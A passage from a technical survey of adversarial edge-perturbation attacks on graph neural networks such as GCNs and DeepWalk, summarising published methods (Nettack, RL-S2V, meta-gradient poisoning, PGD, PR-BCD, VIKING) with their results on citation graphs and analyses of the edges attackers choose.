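The exhaustive test in *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks* answers most of the objection about budgets. Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary two-layer GCN and kept its weights fixed. For every node, they tried every possible change to one edge at that node and recorded whether any of them changed the node's predicted class. The result is the exact worst case for one direct change, because the test doesn't rely on a surrogate or a greedy search.

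| Permitted change | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| Add one edge | 79.57% | 84.66% |
| Delete one edge | 14.26% | 13.77% |
| Either | 79.57% | 84.66% |

For about four in five nodes, adding a single edge could change the prediction. Allowing deletions as well didn't raise the figure, so whenever deleting an edge could change a node's prediction, adding one could too. Chen and colleagues also found exceptions to the rule that having many neighbours of the same class protects a node. One Cora paper had 12 edges and only papers of its own class within two hops, yet a single added edge changed its prediction.

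The test counts any change of predicted class, including changes at nodes the GCN had already misclassified. These nodes may well be the easiest to flip, so the share of correctly classified nodes that flipped could be lower than 79.57%, but not by much. If the model classified 80% of the nodes correctly and all the misclassified ones flipped, then about 74% of the correctly classified nodes must also have flipped.

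The conditions favour the attacker in other ways. Chen and colleagues could check each of roughly 2,700 possible neighbours on the model itself, and they didn't limit themselves to plausible-looking edges. The model's weights stayed fixed, so the test doesn't cover retraining. The results show that a harmful edge exists for most nodes, but a real attacker would still have to find it.

### An attack that sees only predicted labels

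Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, gave the attacker much less information. Their method, RL-S2V, submits a changed graph and receives only the class the model predicts for the target. It doesn't use the model's weights, gradients or class probabilities.

RL-S2V learns to attack by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward:

1. It starts with the graph and a target node.
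2. It picks one end of an edge, then the other end, and adds or removes that edge.
3. Once it has used its budget, it gets a reward of +1 if the model misclassifies the target and −1 if it doesn't.
4. From many such attempts at many targets, a graph neural network learns to estimate the eventual reward of each choice.

Picking an edge's two ends separately keeps the number of options manageable. On Cora, which has 2,708 nodes, the method scores about 5,400 options for an edge, compared with 7.3 million if it scored every ordered pair. Because a single network learns from all the targets, the method can also attack nodes for which it has never queried the model.

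For node classification, Dai and colleagues only allowed the attacker to delete one edge within two hops of the target. The GCN's weights stayed fixed. They also ran an exhaustive search, which gives the best result any attack could achieve under these rules:

| Attack | Cora accuracy | Citeseer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 71.6% |
| Random deletion | 78.5% | 67.6% |
| Gradient attack | 71.3% | 63.0% |
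| RL-S2V | 71.2% | 62.7% |
| Exhaustive search | 70.7% | 62.5% |

RL-S2V came within half a point of the best possible result on both graphs. It did slightly better than the gradient attack, even though that attack had access to the model's internals. Keeping the model's weights and probabilities secret therefore offers little protection if an attacker can query the model freely.

Accuracy fell by only about ten points because the rules allowed only deletions. On each graph, the exhaustive search flipped about 13% of the nodes that the GCN had classified correctly. This is close to the 14% that Chen and colleagues found for deletions, even though they considered only edges at the target node and counted any change of class. Two research groups got similar results under slightly different rules, so it is fairly certain that deletions are a weak attack.

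Dai and colleagues also tested RL-S2V on 500 more nodes without letting it query the model about them. On Cora, accuracy fell from 80.2% to 75.0%, a little over half of the largest possible drop. On Citeseer, it fell from 72.6% to 66.0%, about two thirds of the largest possible drop, though random deletion achieved nearly half of the largest possible drop there. So RL-S2V had learned something general about which edges the GCN depends on, but it was considerably stronger when it could query the model about the specific target.

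The GCN had to recognise abnormal transactions in a network of 2.4 million buyers, sellers and credit cards. RL-S2V could query the model about its targets in this experiment, and it lowered the accuracy from 88.7% to 85.4% by deleting one edge per target. Dai and colleagues say that changing two edges would reduce the GCN's accuracy to 60% or lower, but they don't specify the graph. They limited the attack to one edge per target because removing more from a node with few edges might change its true class.

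### Targeted attacks on DeepWalk

Bojchevski and Günnemann tested their eigenvector-based attack on DeepWalk by targeting each node of Cora-ML in turn. They changed only edges at the target, because changes elsewhere did much less damage in early trials. They allowed $d+3$ edge changes per target, one more than Nettack's budget.

On average, DeepWalk misclassified 77.89% of the targets after this attack and 33.64% after the same number of random changes. Both figures count every node with a negative margin, so they include nodes that DeepWalk already misclassified on the clean graph. Low-degree nodes were easier to flip. The attack still flipped some of the highest-degree nodes, which random changes never did.

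Nettack flipped a larger share of its targets than the DeepWalk attack did, with a smaller budget and without any model of DeepWalk. The comparison isn't fair, because Zügner and colleagues attacked 40 selected nodes per split and Bojchevski and Günnemann attacked the whole graph. But differences between the methods could also favour Nettack. It rescores all the remaining changes after each step, whereas the DeepWalk attack scores each change once on the clean graph and takes the best $d+3$ together, without accounting for edges that reinforce each other or make each other redundant. Nettack also uses the words in each paper, which can help it find new neighbours that clearly belong to another class.

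Both budgets exceed the target's degree, so the objection about outnumbered neighbours also applies to the DeepWalk results. It is harder to answer for DeepWalk because an exhaustive test would require retraining the model for every possible edge, which isn't practical. Chang and colleagues lowered DeepWalk's accuracy on Cora by 5 to 6 points with one-edge attacks, but the attacks didn't use class labels or search for the best edge for each target. The evidence that DeepWalk fails after many changes at the target is therefore strong, but the evidence that one edge is usually enough is much weaker than it is for the GCN.

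### Replications with tuned models

The early experiments did not show how much their results depended on the choice of targets and on how carefully the researchers trained the model. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) repeated seven attacks on six graphs in about 453,000 experiments, using five splits. They tuned each model's settings, such as the number of layers and the learning rate, on the clean graph before the attack, and tuned the attackers' surrogates the same way.

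They also chose targets differently. Each set of 50 contained the 10 correctly classified nodes with the highest degree, the 10 with the lowest, the 10 with the highest margin, the 10 with the lowest and 10 random ones. The table gives the percentage of targets that a tuned GCN misclassified after one changed edge. PR-BCD is an attack designed for large graphs, and the simple baseline picks nodes by their degree and features without a model.

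| Attack | Cora, fixed model | Cora, retrained | Citeseer, fixed model | Citeseer, retrained | PubMed, fixed model | PubMed, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 29.6 | 33.5 | 28.1 | 36.4 | 33.7 | 34.1 |
| PR-BCD | 32.1 | 32.8 | 34.5 | 34.3 | 29.6 | 29.6 |
| Simple baseline | 13.2 | 15.5 | 15.2 | 16.3 | 10.9 | 9.7 |

Changing one edge causes the model to misclassify about a third of the target nodes, and changing five raises this to about 70% on Cora and Citeseer. Carefully tuned models were generally more vulnerable than models with fixed settings on these two graphs, though tuning sometimes helped on PubMed.

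A third is far less than the four in five that Chen and colleagues found for one edge on Cora. Part of the gap comes from the choice of targets. Ngo and colleagues chose 20 of their 50 nodes for high degree or high margin. If all 20 resisted the attack, a rate of 29.6% would mean that about half of the other 30 flipped. Another part probably comes from the search, since Nettack chooses its edge using a surrogate model, while the exhaustive test tries every edge on the model itself. The exhaustive test also counts nodes that the model misclassified before any edge changed. The two results are compatible because a harmful edge exists for most nodes, but an attacker without access to the model finds one for a smaller share of them.

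Ngo and colleagues argue that Nettack's way of picking targets leaves out high-degree nodes and so overstates how fragile these models are. In their tests, the average misclassification rate for the highest-degree nodes was only 5% to 28%, depending on the attack and the model. This doesn't contradict the 95% failure rate for nodes with over 100 edges in the earlier experiment, because that experiment allowed more edge changes for nodes with higher degree, while Ngo and colleagues allowed at most five.

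However, the ten highest-degree nodes make up 20% of the targets but only about 0.5% of Cora's test nodes, so the average may understate the risk to an ordinary paper, which has only a few edges. The exhaustive test gives a better estimate of the share of all nodes that one edge can flip, though it covers only one type of model.

On average across three graphs and four kinds of model, Nettack's success rate with one changed edge was also higher against the retrained models (32.5%) than against the fixed ones (27.8%). This is surprising because the attacker plans the change without knowing how retraining will turn out. Some of the difference may not come from the attack. The original model had classified every target correctly, ten of them by the smallest margins in the test set, so a newly trained model would probably get a few of those wrong even on the clean graph.

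### Whether newer models fare better

Ngo and colleagues compared the GCN with three later models that have no special defences: GraphSAGE, GIN and PNA. The models differ mainly in how they combine the neighbours' vectors. GIN adds them, and PNA uses several kinds of summary at once. GraphSAGE gives a node's own vector a separate set of weights, so adding a neighbour doesn't directly reduce that vector's influence the way it does in a GCN.

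GraphSAGE was slightly more robust than the other models on the three citation graphs. Without retraining, Nettack made GraphSAGE misclassify 44.8% of the targets, averaged over these graphs and budgets of one to five edges, and GIN was next at 48.5%. With retraining, GraphSAGE misclassified 48.0% of the targets, and the other models misclassified between 53.4% and 57.4%.

The advantage disappeared on a larger citation graph, OGB-Arxiv (169,343 papers), where only three of the seven attacks and two of the models finished within the 120-hour limit. The strongest attack, SGA, plans its changes using only a small part of the graph around the target. Changing one edge altered the predicted class of 36.7% of the targets for a fixed GCN and 40.7% for GraphSAGE. With five edges, the rates rose to 58.7% and 71.3%. Which model is more robust therefore depends on the graph and the attack.

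Low homophily doesn't protect a GCN either. On Squirrel and Chameleon, two graphs in which joined nodes often have different classes, Nettack flipped only 1.9% and 3.1% of the targets with one edge, but a gradient attack called FGA flipped 62.4% on both. Testing with Nettack alone would have made the GCN look nearly immune. Squirrel has about 42 edges per node and Chameleon 16, compared with 2 in Cora, so a high average degree doesn't guarantee safety, although the results varied a lot between runs.

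Two other recent papers tested models with Nettack. In *GJDNet*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) switched off Nettack's feature changes and attacked several models on Cora. The accuracy of the GCN and two older defended models dropped sharply once the attack made more than two changes, while that of their new defence stayed stable. *GRAPHTEXTACK* (2025), which studies graph networks enhanced with language models, reports accuracy over whole graphs instead of the share of targets that flip. On WikiCS, for example, accuracy under Nettack fell from 74.6% to 71.2% as the budget grew fivefold.

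## Experiments that attack the whole graph

To lower a model's accuracy over a whole graph, an attacker has to spread a limited number of edge changes across thousands of neighbourhoods. Nettack, which attacks a single node, may make up to $d+2$ changes against a target with $d$ edges. Applying the same limit to every node in Cora-ML would allow about 21,600 changes, 2.7 times the number of edges in the graph. A typical whole-graph attack may change only 5% of the edges, or 399 on Cora-ML. Because each edge joins two nodes, at most 798 of the 2,810 nodes can gain or lose an edge.

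A changed edge also doesn't always harm both of the nodes it connects. In the six-node example, adding $t$–$r$ turns $t$ red but leaves $r$ red, with a score of −0.633. The attacker therefore has to choose which nodes to attack. Nodes with a large margin need too many edge changes before the model misclassifies them, and targeting nodes that it already misclassifies doesn't lower its accuracy.

### Differentiating through training

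Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, introduced a poisoning attack that takes the model's training into account. Let $W_s$ be the model's weights after $s$ training steps. Each step moves the weights a little way down the gradient of the training loss, which depends on the graph:

$$W_{s+1} = W_s - \alpha\,\nabla_W \mathcal L_{\text{train}}(W_s, A)$$

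where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The final weights $W_T$ are therefore a function of $A$, and the attacker can differentiate through all $T$ steps. If $\mathcal L$ is the loss the attacker wants to raise, its derivative for one pair of nodes is

$$\frac{d\mathcal L}{dA_{uv}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial A_{uv}} + \frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial W_T}\,\frac{dW_T}{dA_{uv}}$$

The term $\partial\mathcal L/\partial A_{uv}$ is the effect of the edge on a model with fixed weights. The product after it is the effect of the edge on what the model learns. Together they make up the meta-gradient. The main version of the attack, Meta-Self, works as follows:

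1. Train a linearised GCN on the labelled nodes and use it to predict the classes of all the others.
2. Start again from random weights and train for 100 steps, storing the weights at each step.
3. Compute the loss on the unlabelled nodes, using the predicted classes in place of the true ones, and work backwards through the 100 steps to get the meta-gradient for every pair of nodes.
4. Reverse the sign for pairs that already share an edge, because the attacker can only remove those. Change the pair with the highest score, unless this would leave a node without edges or fail Nettack's test on the degree distribution.
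5. Return to step 2 with the changed graph until the budget runs out.

Zügner and Günnemann gave the models labels for 10% of the nodes. They attacked five random splits of each graph and trained each model ten times per attack. The table gives the accuracy on the unlabelled nodes after Meta-Self changed a given share of the edges:

| Model and graph | Clean | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
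| GCN, Cora-ML | 83.4% | 83.0% | 75.5% | 65.5% |
| GCN, Citeseer | 71.5% | 70.8% | 65.4% | 61.4% |
| GCN, PolBlogs | 93.6% | 88.6% | 77.5% | 73.9% |
| DeepWalk, Cora-ML | 79.7% | 78.9% | 71.9% | 63.0% |
| DeepWalk, Citeseer | 65.2% | 64.8% | 65.4% | 64.0% |
| DeepWalk, PolBlogs | 94.7% | 93.4% | 41.0% | 39.3% |

Changing 399 edges in Cora-ML lowered the GCN's accuracy by 7.9 points. This is about 200 extra errors among the 2,529 unlabelled papers, or one for every two changed edges. When only 1% of edges were changed, the loss was too small to distinguish from chance. On Citeseer, changing 5% of edges was enough to make the GCN less accurate than a classifier that uses only the words in each paper.

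The attack was planned on a GCN, and its effect on DeepWalk varied widely. On PolBlogs, which has two classes, DeepWalk ended up less accurate than guessing. On Citeseer, DeepWalk lost almost no accuracy to this attack but was vulnerable to others. DICE, which removes random edges within classes and adds random edges between them, lowered DeepWalk's accuracy there to 60.9% with the same 5% budget. Nettack, aimed at one random node after another, lowered it to 58.8%.

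Zügner and Günnemann also tested how much of the damage comes from training. They trained one GCN on clean Cora-ML and another on a version with 25% of the edges changed. The weights trained on the clean graph gave 85% accuracy on that graph and 83% on the changed one. The weights trained on the changed graph gave 52% on the clean graph and less than 50% on the changed one. Almost all the damage was therefore in the weights. The model learns from only 281 labelled papers, which may explain why a few hundred edges can do so much harm.

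An attack that drops the training term from the meta-gradient confirms this. With 5% of the edges changed, it lowered the GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML only to 82.8%, while the full method lowered it to 75.5%.

The attack works well only when the attacker has access to most of the graph. When Zügner and Günnemann planned it using only a part of the graph containing 30% of the nodes and changed 10% of the edges, the GCN's accuracy fell by 4.6 points to 78.8% on Cora-ML and by 0.2 points to 71.3% on Citeseer.

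### Relaxing edges to fractions

The meta-gradient attack changes one edge at a time. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) instead describes an attack that adjusts all pairs of nodes together. It gives each pair a number between 0 and 1 for how far to change it. Because these numbers are continuous, the attacker can improve them with ordinary gradient steps. After each step, the method, called projected gradient descent (PGD), brings the numbers back within the budget by subtracting the same amount from all of them, then setting anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1.

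Suppose a gradient step leaves four node pairs with values of 1.3, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and the budget is 2. Cutting the largest value to 1 still leaves a total of 2.4. Subtracting 0.15 from each value and then limiting the results to between 0 and 1 gives 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, which add up to 2.

The attacker can't add three quarters of a citation, so the last stage treats the numbers as probabilities. In the example, it always changes the first pair, changes the second with probability 0.75 and the third with probability 0.25, and leaves the fourth alone. Xu and colleagues draw 20 samples this way and keep the most damaging one that stays within the budget.

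Plain PGD assumes a model with fixed weights. For a model that retrains, they also built a min-max version, which alternates between changing the edges and training the weights on the changed graph. They tested two losses: cross-entropy, which is the negative log-probability of a node's class, and a margin loss borrowed from attacks on image classifiers. The GCN had 140 labelled papers on Cora and 120 on Citeseer. The table gives its accuracy on 1,000 test papers after changes to 5% of the edges:

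| Attack | Cora, fixed model | Citeseer, fixed model | Cora, retrained | Citeseer, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 71.1% | – | – |
| DICE | 81.1% | 70.2% | – | – |
| Greedy gradient | 74.8% | 65.4% | – | – |
| Meta-Self | 77.3% | 68.8% | 70.4% | 60.3% |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 72.0% | 64.0% | – | – |
| PGD, margin loss | 72.2% | 62.9% | – | – |
| Min-max, cross-entropy | 73.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% | 62.5% |
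| Min-max, margin loss | 74.0% | 65.3% | 69.5% | 60.4% |

Against a fixed model, PGD and the greedy attack, which is a version of Meta-Self without retraining, both did more damage than Meta-Self. Planning for retraining is therefore a handicap against a fixed model, though it is essential if the model will be retrained. Meta-Self and the min-max attack did about equally well against retrained models. Xu and colleagues warn that those results aren't quite fair, because the retrained weights may be poor for reasons unrelated to the attack.

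PGD with cross-entropy loss lowered accuracy on Cora by 9.8 points after changing about 270 edges. If accuracy fell by the same amount across the whole graph, the attack caused about 265 extra errors, or nearly one per changed edge. Further changes have less effect, presumably because the attack flips the predictions for the easiest nodes first. In another run, accuracy fell from 81.9% on the clean graph to 72.1%, 67.3%, 63.3% and 59.8% after changes to 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of the edges.

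### Graphs with millions of nodes

PGD keeps a number for every pair of nodes, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. Attacking PubMed, which has 19,717 nodes, takes about 20 GB. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* attacked a graph of 2.5 million nodes, which has about 3.1 trillion pairs, by changing both the loss and the search.

Cross-entropy rewards the attacker for making wrong predictions even more wrong. For a node whose correct class has probability $p$, the slope of the loss with respect to that class's score is $-(1-p)$. A misclassified node with $p=0.05$ therefore has a slope of −0.95, while a correctly classified node with $p=0.55$ has a slope of −0.45, although only misclassifying the second would lower the accuracy. In an attack on PubMed with a budget of 1% of the edges, the attack using cross-entropy used much of its budget on nodes that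 were already misclassified. The margin loss ignores misclassified nodes but has the same slope for all the others, so an attack can waste edges on nodes that are too secure to flip.

The replacement is the hyperbolic tangent of the margin, with the sign reversed:

$$\tanh\left(\max_{k\ne c} z_k - z_c\right)$$

Here $z_c$ is the score of the correct class before the softmax. The slope is 1 at the decision boundary, 0.42 at a distance of one unit and 0.01 at three, so the attack concentrates on nodes that are close to flipping. The slope stays positive just past the boundary, so the attack keeps pushing a newly flipped node farther from it. A loss that ignored every misclassified node made a greedy attack more than three times as strong but hardly improved PGD. One likely reason is that nodes moved back across the boundary once the attack stopped pushing them.

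The search method, PR-BCD, works on a random block of node pairs instead of all pairs. After each gradient step, it keeps the promising pairs and replaces the rest with new random ones. Later it stops replacing pairs, refines the numbers for the remaining pairs, and samples the final edges as PGD does. Memory use depends on the block size. The attack is about as strong as PGD on small graphs.

PR-BCD never evaluates most of the possible edges in a large graph. On OGB-Arxiv, *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* used blocks of 3 million node pairs for 400 rounds. Even if every block had been entirely new, the attack would have covered only about 8% of the graph's 14.3 billion pairs. The attacker doesn't need to find the best edges because so many are harmful, though block size matters more as graphs grow.

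The 2.5-million-node result assumes that the model's weights are fixed and that the attacker knows the model, the graph and the labels. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) applies the same block search to poisoning. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) notes that direct poisoning attacks on larger graphs may have to differentiate through fewer training steps to remain practical.

### The general attack on DeepWalk

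All these attacks use labels or a model's predictions, but Bojchevski and Günnemann's general attack on DeepWalk uses neither. It uses the eigenvalue estimate to pick the edges that should most increase the embedding's loss. Accuracy drops as a side effect, and they use it as an indirect measure of the embedding's quality.

They removed the highest-ranked edges from Cora-ML and Citeseer, retrained several models on what was left and measured the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. One of the models was label propagation, a method that spreads the known labels along the edges without using features or learned weights. The table gives the loss in F1, in points:

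| Edges removed | DeepWalk, factorised | DeepWalk, skip-gram | Label propagation | GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, 250 (3.1%) | 3.59 | 3.97 | 5.78 | 3.34 |
| Cora-ML, 500 (6.3%) | 5.22 | 4.71 | 8.95 | 2.33 |
| Citeseer, 250 (6.8%) | 7.59 | 5.73 | 4.99 | 2.21 |
| Citeseer, 500 (13.6%) | 9.68 | 11.47 | 6.27 | 8.61 |

The factorised and skip-gram versions of DeepWalk lost similar amounts of performance, so the matrix is a good enough model of DeepWalk for planning an attack. The choice of edges also mattered. Removing the 500 most central edges of Cora-ML instead lowered skip-gram DeepWalk's score by only 1.22 points.

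The GCN's results are uneven. On Cora-ML it lost 3.34 points after the attack removed 250 edges but only 2.33 after it removed 500, even though the 500 edges include the 250. Removing the 250 most central edges instead led to a loss of 6.33 points, while removing the 500 most central led to a loss of only 0.64. Bojchevski and Günnemann don't give error margins for these figures, and random variation between training runs is the most likely explanation. The Citeseer result is more convincing, because the GCN lost 8.61 points after the attack removed 500 edges and only 1.40 after the 500 most central edges were removed. The smaller differences are weak evidence of how well the attack transfers to a GCN.

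On PolBlogs, adding edges did more damage than removing them. Adding 6% more edges, about 1,000, lowered DeepWalk's classification performance by more than 23%. One way Bojchevski and Günnemann chose the new edges was to add several times too many at random and then use the attack to decide which to remove. This worked better than ranking absent edges on the clean graph.

An attacker may not be able to change every node's edges. On Cora-ML, Bojchevski and Günnemann barred their attack from changing the edges of a random half of the nodes, which excludes about three quarters of all node pairs. The attack did less damage but still beat their baselines.

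### Poisoning DeepWalk with the help of labels

Gupta and Chakraborty (2021), in *VIKING*, tested whether labels would make such an attack stronger. Their method doesn't model DeepWalk at all. It computes the share of each node's neighbours that belong to the node's own class and combines the shares into one number:

$$\theta = \sqrt{\sum_u \left(\frac{\text{neighbours of } u \text{ in the class of } u}{\text{all neighbours of } u}\right)^2}$$

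It then makes the changes that individually lower $\theta$ the most. In the six-node graph every share is 1, so $\theta = \sqrt6 \approx 2.449$. Adding $t$–$r$ lowers the shares of $t$ and $r$ to 1/2 and $\theta$ to 2.121. Adding $a$–$r$ lowers $\theta$ only to 2.194, because $a$ has more blue neighbours. The method therefore tends to add edges between low-degree nodes of different classes, the same choice that follows from the analysis of a GCN.

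Gupta and Chakraborty allowed 1,000 changes, about 12.5% of the edges in Cora-ML, and compared VIKING with random changes and with the label-free attack. The table gives F1 scores on Cora-ML, in a form equal to accuracy when each node has one class:

| Model and type of change | Clean | Random | Label-free | VIKING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk, additions | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| DeepWalk, removals | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
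| GCN, additions | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| GCN, removals | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Labels helped attackers most when they added edges. An existing edge in a citation graph usually joins two papers from the same field, so an attacker who removes edges seldom needs to check their labels. A new edge does harm by joining nodes from different classes, and labels identify those pairs directly. For removals, the label-free attack on DeepWalk was slightly stronger than VIKING.

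In this comparison, adding edges chosen by the label-free attack did less damage than adding random ones. Bojchevski and Günnemann had reported the opposite, so labels may help less with additions than the table suggests. The results might differ because, for example, Gupta and Chakraborty used the version of the attack that ranks absent edges directly.

On PolBlogs, adding 1,000 edges chosen by VIKING lowered DeepWalk's score from 0.95 to 0.81 and the GCN's from 0.96 to 0.90. On Citeseer, a mix of additions and removals lowered factorised DeepWalk's score from 0.69 to 0.49, but random changes alone lowered it to 0.55. The Citeseer budget is unclear. Gupta and Chakraborty give it as 18.74% of the edges, but 1,000 is 13.5% of the 7,388 edges they list, or about 27% if that count includes each edge twice, as it seems to.

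The version of VIKING described so far uses the true class of every node. A second version uses only 10% of the labels and predicts the rest with DeepWalk and logistic regression. Gupta and Chakraborty found that it performed comparably to the first.

### Attacks on a GCN without labels

A label-free attack on a GCN had a much weaker effect. Zhang and colleagues changed 1,000 edges on Cora, equal to about 18% of the graph's edges, and tested ten GCNs with fixed weights. Their method uses node features to find the changes that should alter the graph filter's output most. Average accuracy fell from 80.06% to 77.88%. Random changes lowered it to 78.30%, and the 0.42-point difference is smaller than the 0.82-point variation they reported for random changes.

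Nearly all the random changes add edges, since only about 0.15% of the pairs of papers in Cora share one. A GCN can therefore lose less than two points of accuracy even when a thousand random citations are added, most of them between different fields.

The most informative comparison is with Xu and colleagues, who also attacked fixed GCNs trained on 140 labelled Cora papers. Their PGD attack lowered accuracy by 9.8 points with about 270 edge changes, while Zhang and colleagues' attack lowered it by 2.2 points with nearly four times as many. PGD therefore did more than 15 times as much damage per changed edge. Retraining can't explain the gap, because neither group retrained its model after the attack. The search method probably doesn't explain it either, since Zhang and colleagues adapted theirs from PGD.

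PGD's objective is a loss based on classes and computed with the model's own weights, so it reflects which nodes are close to changing class and in which direction to push them. Zhang and colleagues instead maximise squared movement in any direction. If the filter is the plain adjacency matrix, joining one node to ten similar nodes moves that node's sum ten times as far as joining it to one, and adds a hundred times as much to the objective, but the node can still be misclassified only once. Their objective therefore favours changes that share a node, while an attacker who wants to lower accuracy would usually spread them out.

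This was a reasonable choice because they wanted to measure stability without assuming any particular task. The same objective did far more damage to their variant of GIN, which doesn't divide by degree.

An attacker doesn't need many true labels. A rough idea of the classes is enough if the attacker also searches for the edges that matter to the model. Zügner and Günnemann ran their attack with the true classes of all the test nodes in place of predicted ones. With 5% of the edges changed, the GCN's accuracy fell to 79.0% on Cora-ML, 65.8% on Citeseer and 74.4% on PolBlogs. With predicted classes, it fell to 75.5%, 65.4% and 77.5%, so true labels helped the attack only on PolBlogs. DICE also had all the true labels, but it chose edges at random within its rules and lowered accuracy on Cora-ML only to 82.0%.

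Retraining adds to the damage when the attacker plans for it, as in the Meta-Self attack. For DeepWalk, the effect of retraining is hard to separate from the rest of the damage, because a changed graph always requires a new embedding.

*SEA* (Wang, 2025) changes only edge weights and leaves every edge in place, so it isn't a structural perturbation in the strict sense. The method compares distances between nodes before and after they pass through a trained model to find where the model is most sensitive, then doubles the weights of the highest-scoring 10% of edges. On Cora, this lowered a GCN's accuracy from 89.54% to 88.31%, while doubling random weights raised it by 0.25 points. The small effect is plausible for a graph with high homophily. Doubling a weight can only strengthen the influence of an existing neighbour, which usually belongs to the same class, whereas a new edge can add evidence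 for a different class.

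## Measurements of the edges that attacks choose

Several studies have examined the graph after an attack to find out how the attacker's edges differ from ordinary ones, which success rates don't show.

### Feature similarity

On citation graphs, attacks tend to connect papers that have few or no words in common. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, measured this with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of words two papers share by the number of words that appear in at least one of them:

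$$J_{uv} = \frac{M_{11}}{M_{01}+M_{10}+M_{11}}$$

Here $M_{11}$ is the number of words that appear in both papers, while $M_{10}$ and $M_{01}$ are the numbers that appear in only the first and only the second. If two papers have 20 words each and share four, the index is $4/(16+16+4)$, or about 0.111. The index excludes words that appear in neither paper, which matters because each paper contains only a small part of the dictionary.

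Wu and colleagues trained a two-layer GCN on a graph they call Cora-ML, although its 2,708 nodes and 5,429 edges match Cora. They attacked the nodes that the GCN classified correctly with a probability of at least 0.8, using FGSM, a gradient method from image classification. Histograms of the index before and after the attack show that these nodes gained many neighbours with low scores.

One Nettack target was a paper with three edges. The attack removed the target's edge to a paper with an index of 0.113 and added edges to two papers that shared no words with the target. Nettack could also have changed the target's words, but did not.

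In that example, even the similar neighbour has a score of only 0.113, so ordinary citations can have low scores too. Wu and colleagues note that a clean graph may contain a few edges with a score of zero. A zero score is a reason to suspect an edge, but it doesn't prove that an attacker added it.

Nettack selects nodes whose features favour the wrong class. Papers on another topic use different words, so the edges it adds usually join nodes with a low Jaccard index, even though it never computes the index. A new edge brings in the neighbour's whole feature vector, while changing a word alters only one entry. Wu and colleagues use this to explain why the attacks they tested changed edges more often than words. Differences in features can't fully explain why attacks work, however, because attacks also succeed on PolBlogs, whose nodes have no features.

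### Homophily

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, checked the classes of the nodes that an attack connects. They ran Nettack three times on each graph, each time on 60 random targets with a budget of one edge per target. They kept the effective attacks on targets that a GCN had classified correctly. Three of the graphs are citation networks with high homophily. FB100 is a social network and Snap is a sample of a patent network. The last two columns give the share of attacks that reduced homophily, first by the nodes' true classes and then by the classes the GCN had predicted on the clean graph.

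| Graph | Classes | Homophily $h$ | Effective attacks | By true class | By predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 0.804 | 150 | 100% | 100% |
| PubMed | 3 | 0.802 | 153 | 100% | 100% |
| Citeseer | 6 | 0.736 | 121 | 100% | 100% |
| FB100 | 2 | 0.531 | 112 | 50% | 100% |
| Snap | 5 | 0.134 | 51 | 64.7% | 100% |

If classes were equal in size, random edges would also join different classes about 86% of the time on Cora and 67% on PubMed, but these rates are far too low for chance to explain 150 out of 150.

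The pattern disappears on the other two graphs when the edges are measured by true class. Half of the edges added to FB100 joined nodes of different classes, the same share that random edges would give with two classes of equal size. On Snap the share was below the 80% that random edges would give with five equal classes. This happened because the GCN often misclassified the new neighbours. On the clean graphs it classified only 56% of the sampled FB100 nodes and 31% of the Snap nodes correctly. When Nettack connected a target to a node of the same true class, the GCN had always assigned that node to a different class.

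Zhu and colleagues also prove that, on a homophilous graph, an edge change can lower the target's margin only if it reduces homophily. Many changes that reduce homophily don't lower the margin. The proof is for a two-layer linear model that takes plain averages over neighbours, and it assumes that every node's features indicate its true class and that the nodes around the target have equal degrees.

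On a graph with low homophily, the effect of connecting a new neighbour to the target depends on the new neighbour's degree. The new neighbour contributes its own features and, through the second layer, those of its neighbours. If it has few neighbours, its own class has the most influence. If it has many, and most belong to other classes, a new neighbour of the target's class can supply more evidence against that class than for it.

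This reversal happens only under narrow conditions. With five classes and a target with ten edges, the new neighbour needs at least seven edges. If the neighbour has 20 edges, homophily must also be below 0.084. Snap's average homophily is 0.134, so the reversal shouldn't happen in Snap for a typical target with ten edges. *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* (2024), a survey, repeats as a general finding for heterophilic graphs that the effect depends on degree.

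### Degree and centrality

The nodes that Nettack connects to its targets usually have few edges. On FB100 and Snap, almost all of them had one or two, and none had more than five, although the average node in FB100 has about 77. This pattern fits the theory for GCNs, in which a neighbour with few edges gets a larger weight and passes on more of its own features.

Bojchevski and Günnemann found no such pattern for DeepWalk. They took the 1,000 edges that their general attack ranked highest on Cora-ML, about one edge in eight, and compared them with the rest. The 1,000 included edges between low-degree, medium-degree and high-degree nodes. The two groups also showed no clear difference in the distribution of edge centrality, a measure of how important an edge is to the network. They concluded that simple rules based on degree or centrality can't identify the harmful edges.

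The two results don't conflict, because the attacks chose from different sets of edges. Bojchevski and Günnemann compared the 1,000 chosen edges with the graph's remaining edges, so the chosen ones seem to be edges that the attack would remove. An attacker who removes edges can choose only from those that exist, whereas an attacker who adds one can pick a low-degree partner from anywhere in the graph. The DeepWalk attack also targeted the whole embedding, not a single node. The comparison covers degree and centrality but not the nodes' classes or words, so the edges could still be unusual in those respects.

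### The noise of each added edge

Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, combined degree and dissimilarity into one score for each possible new edge. For a target $u$ and a new neighbour $v$, the noise is

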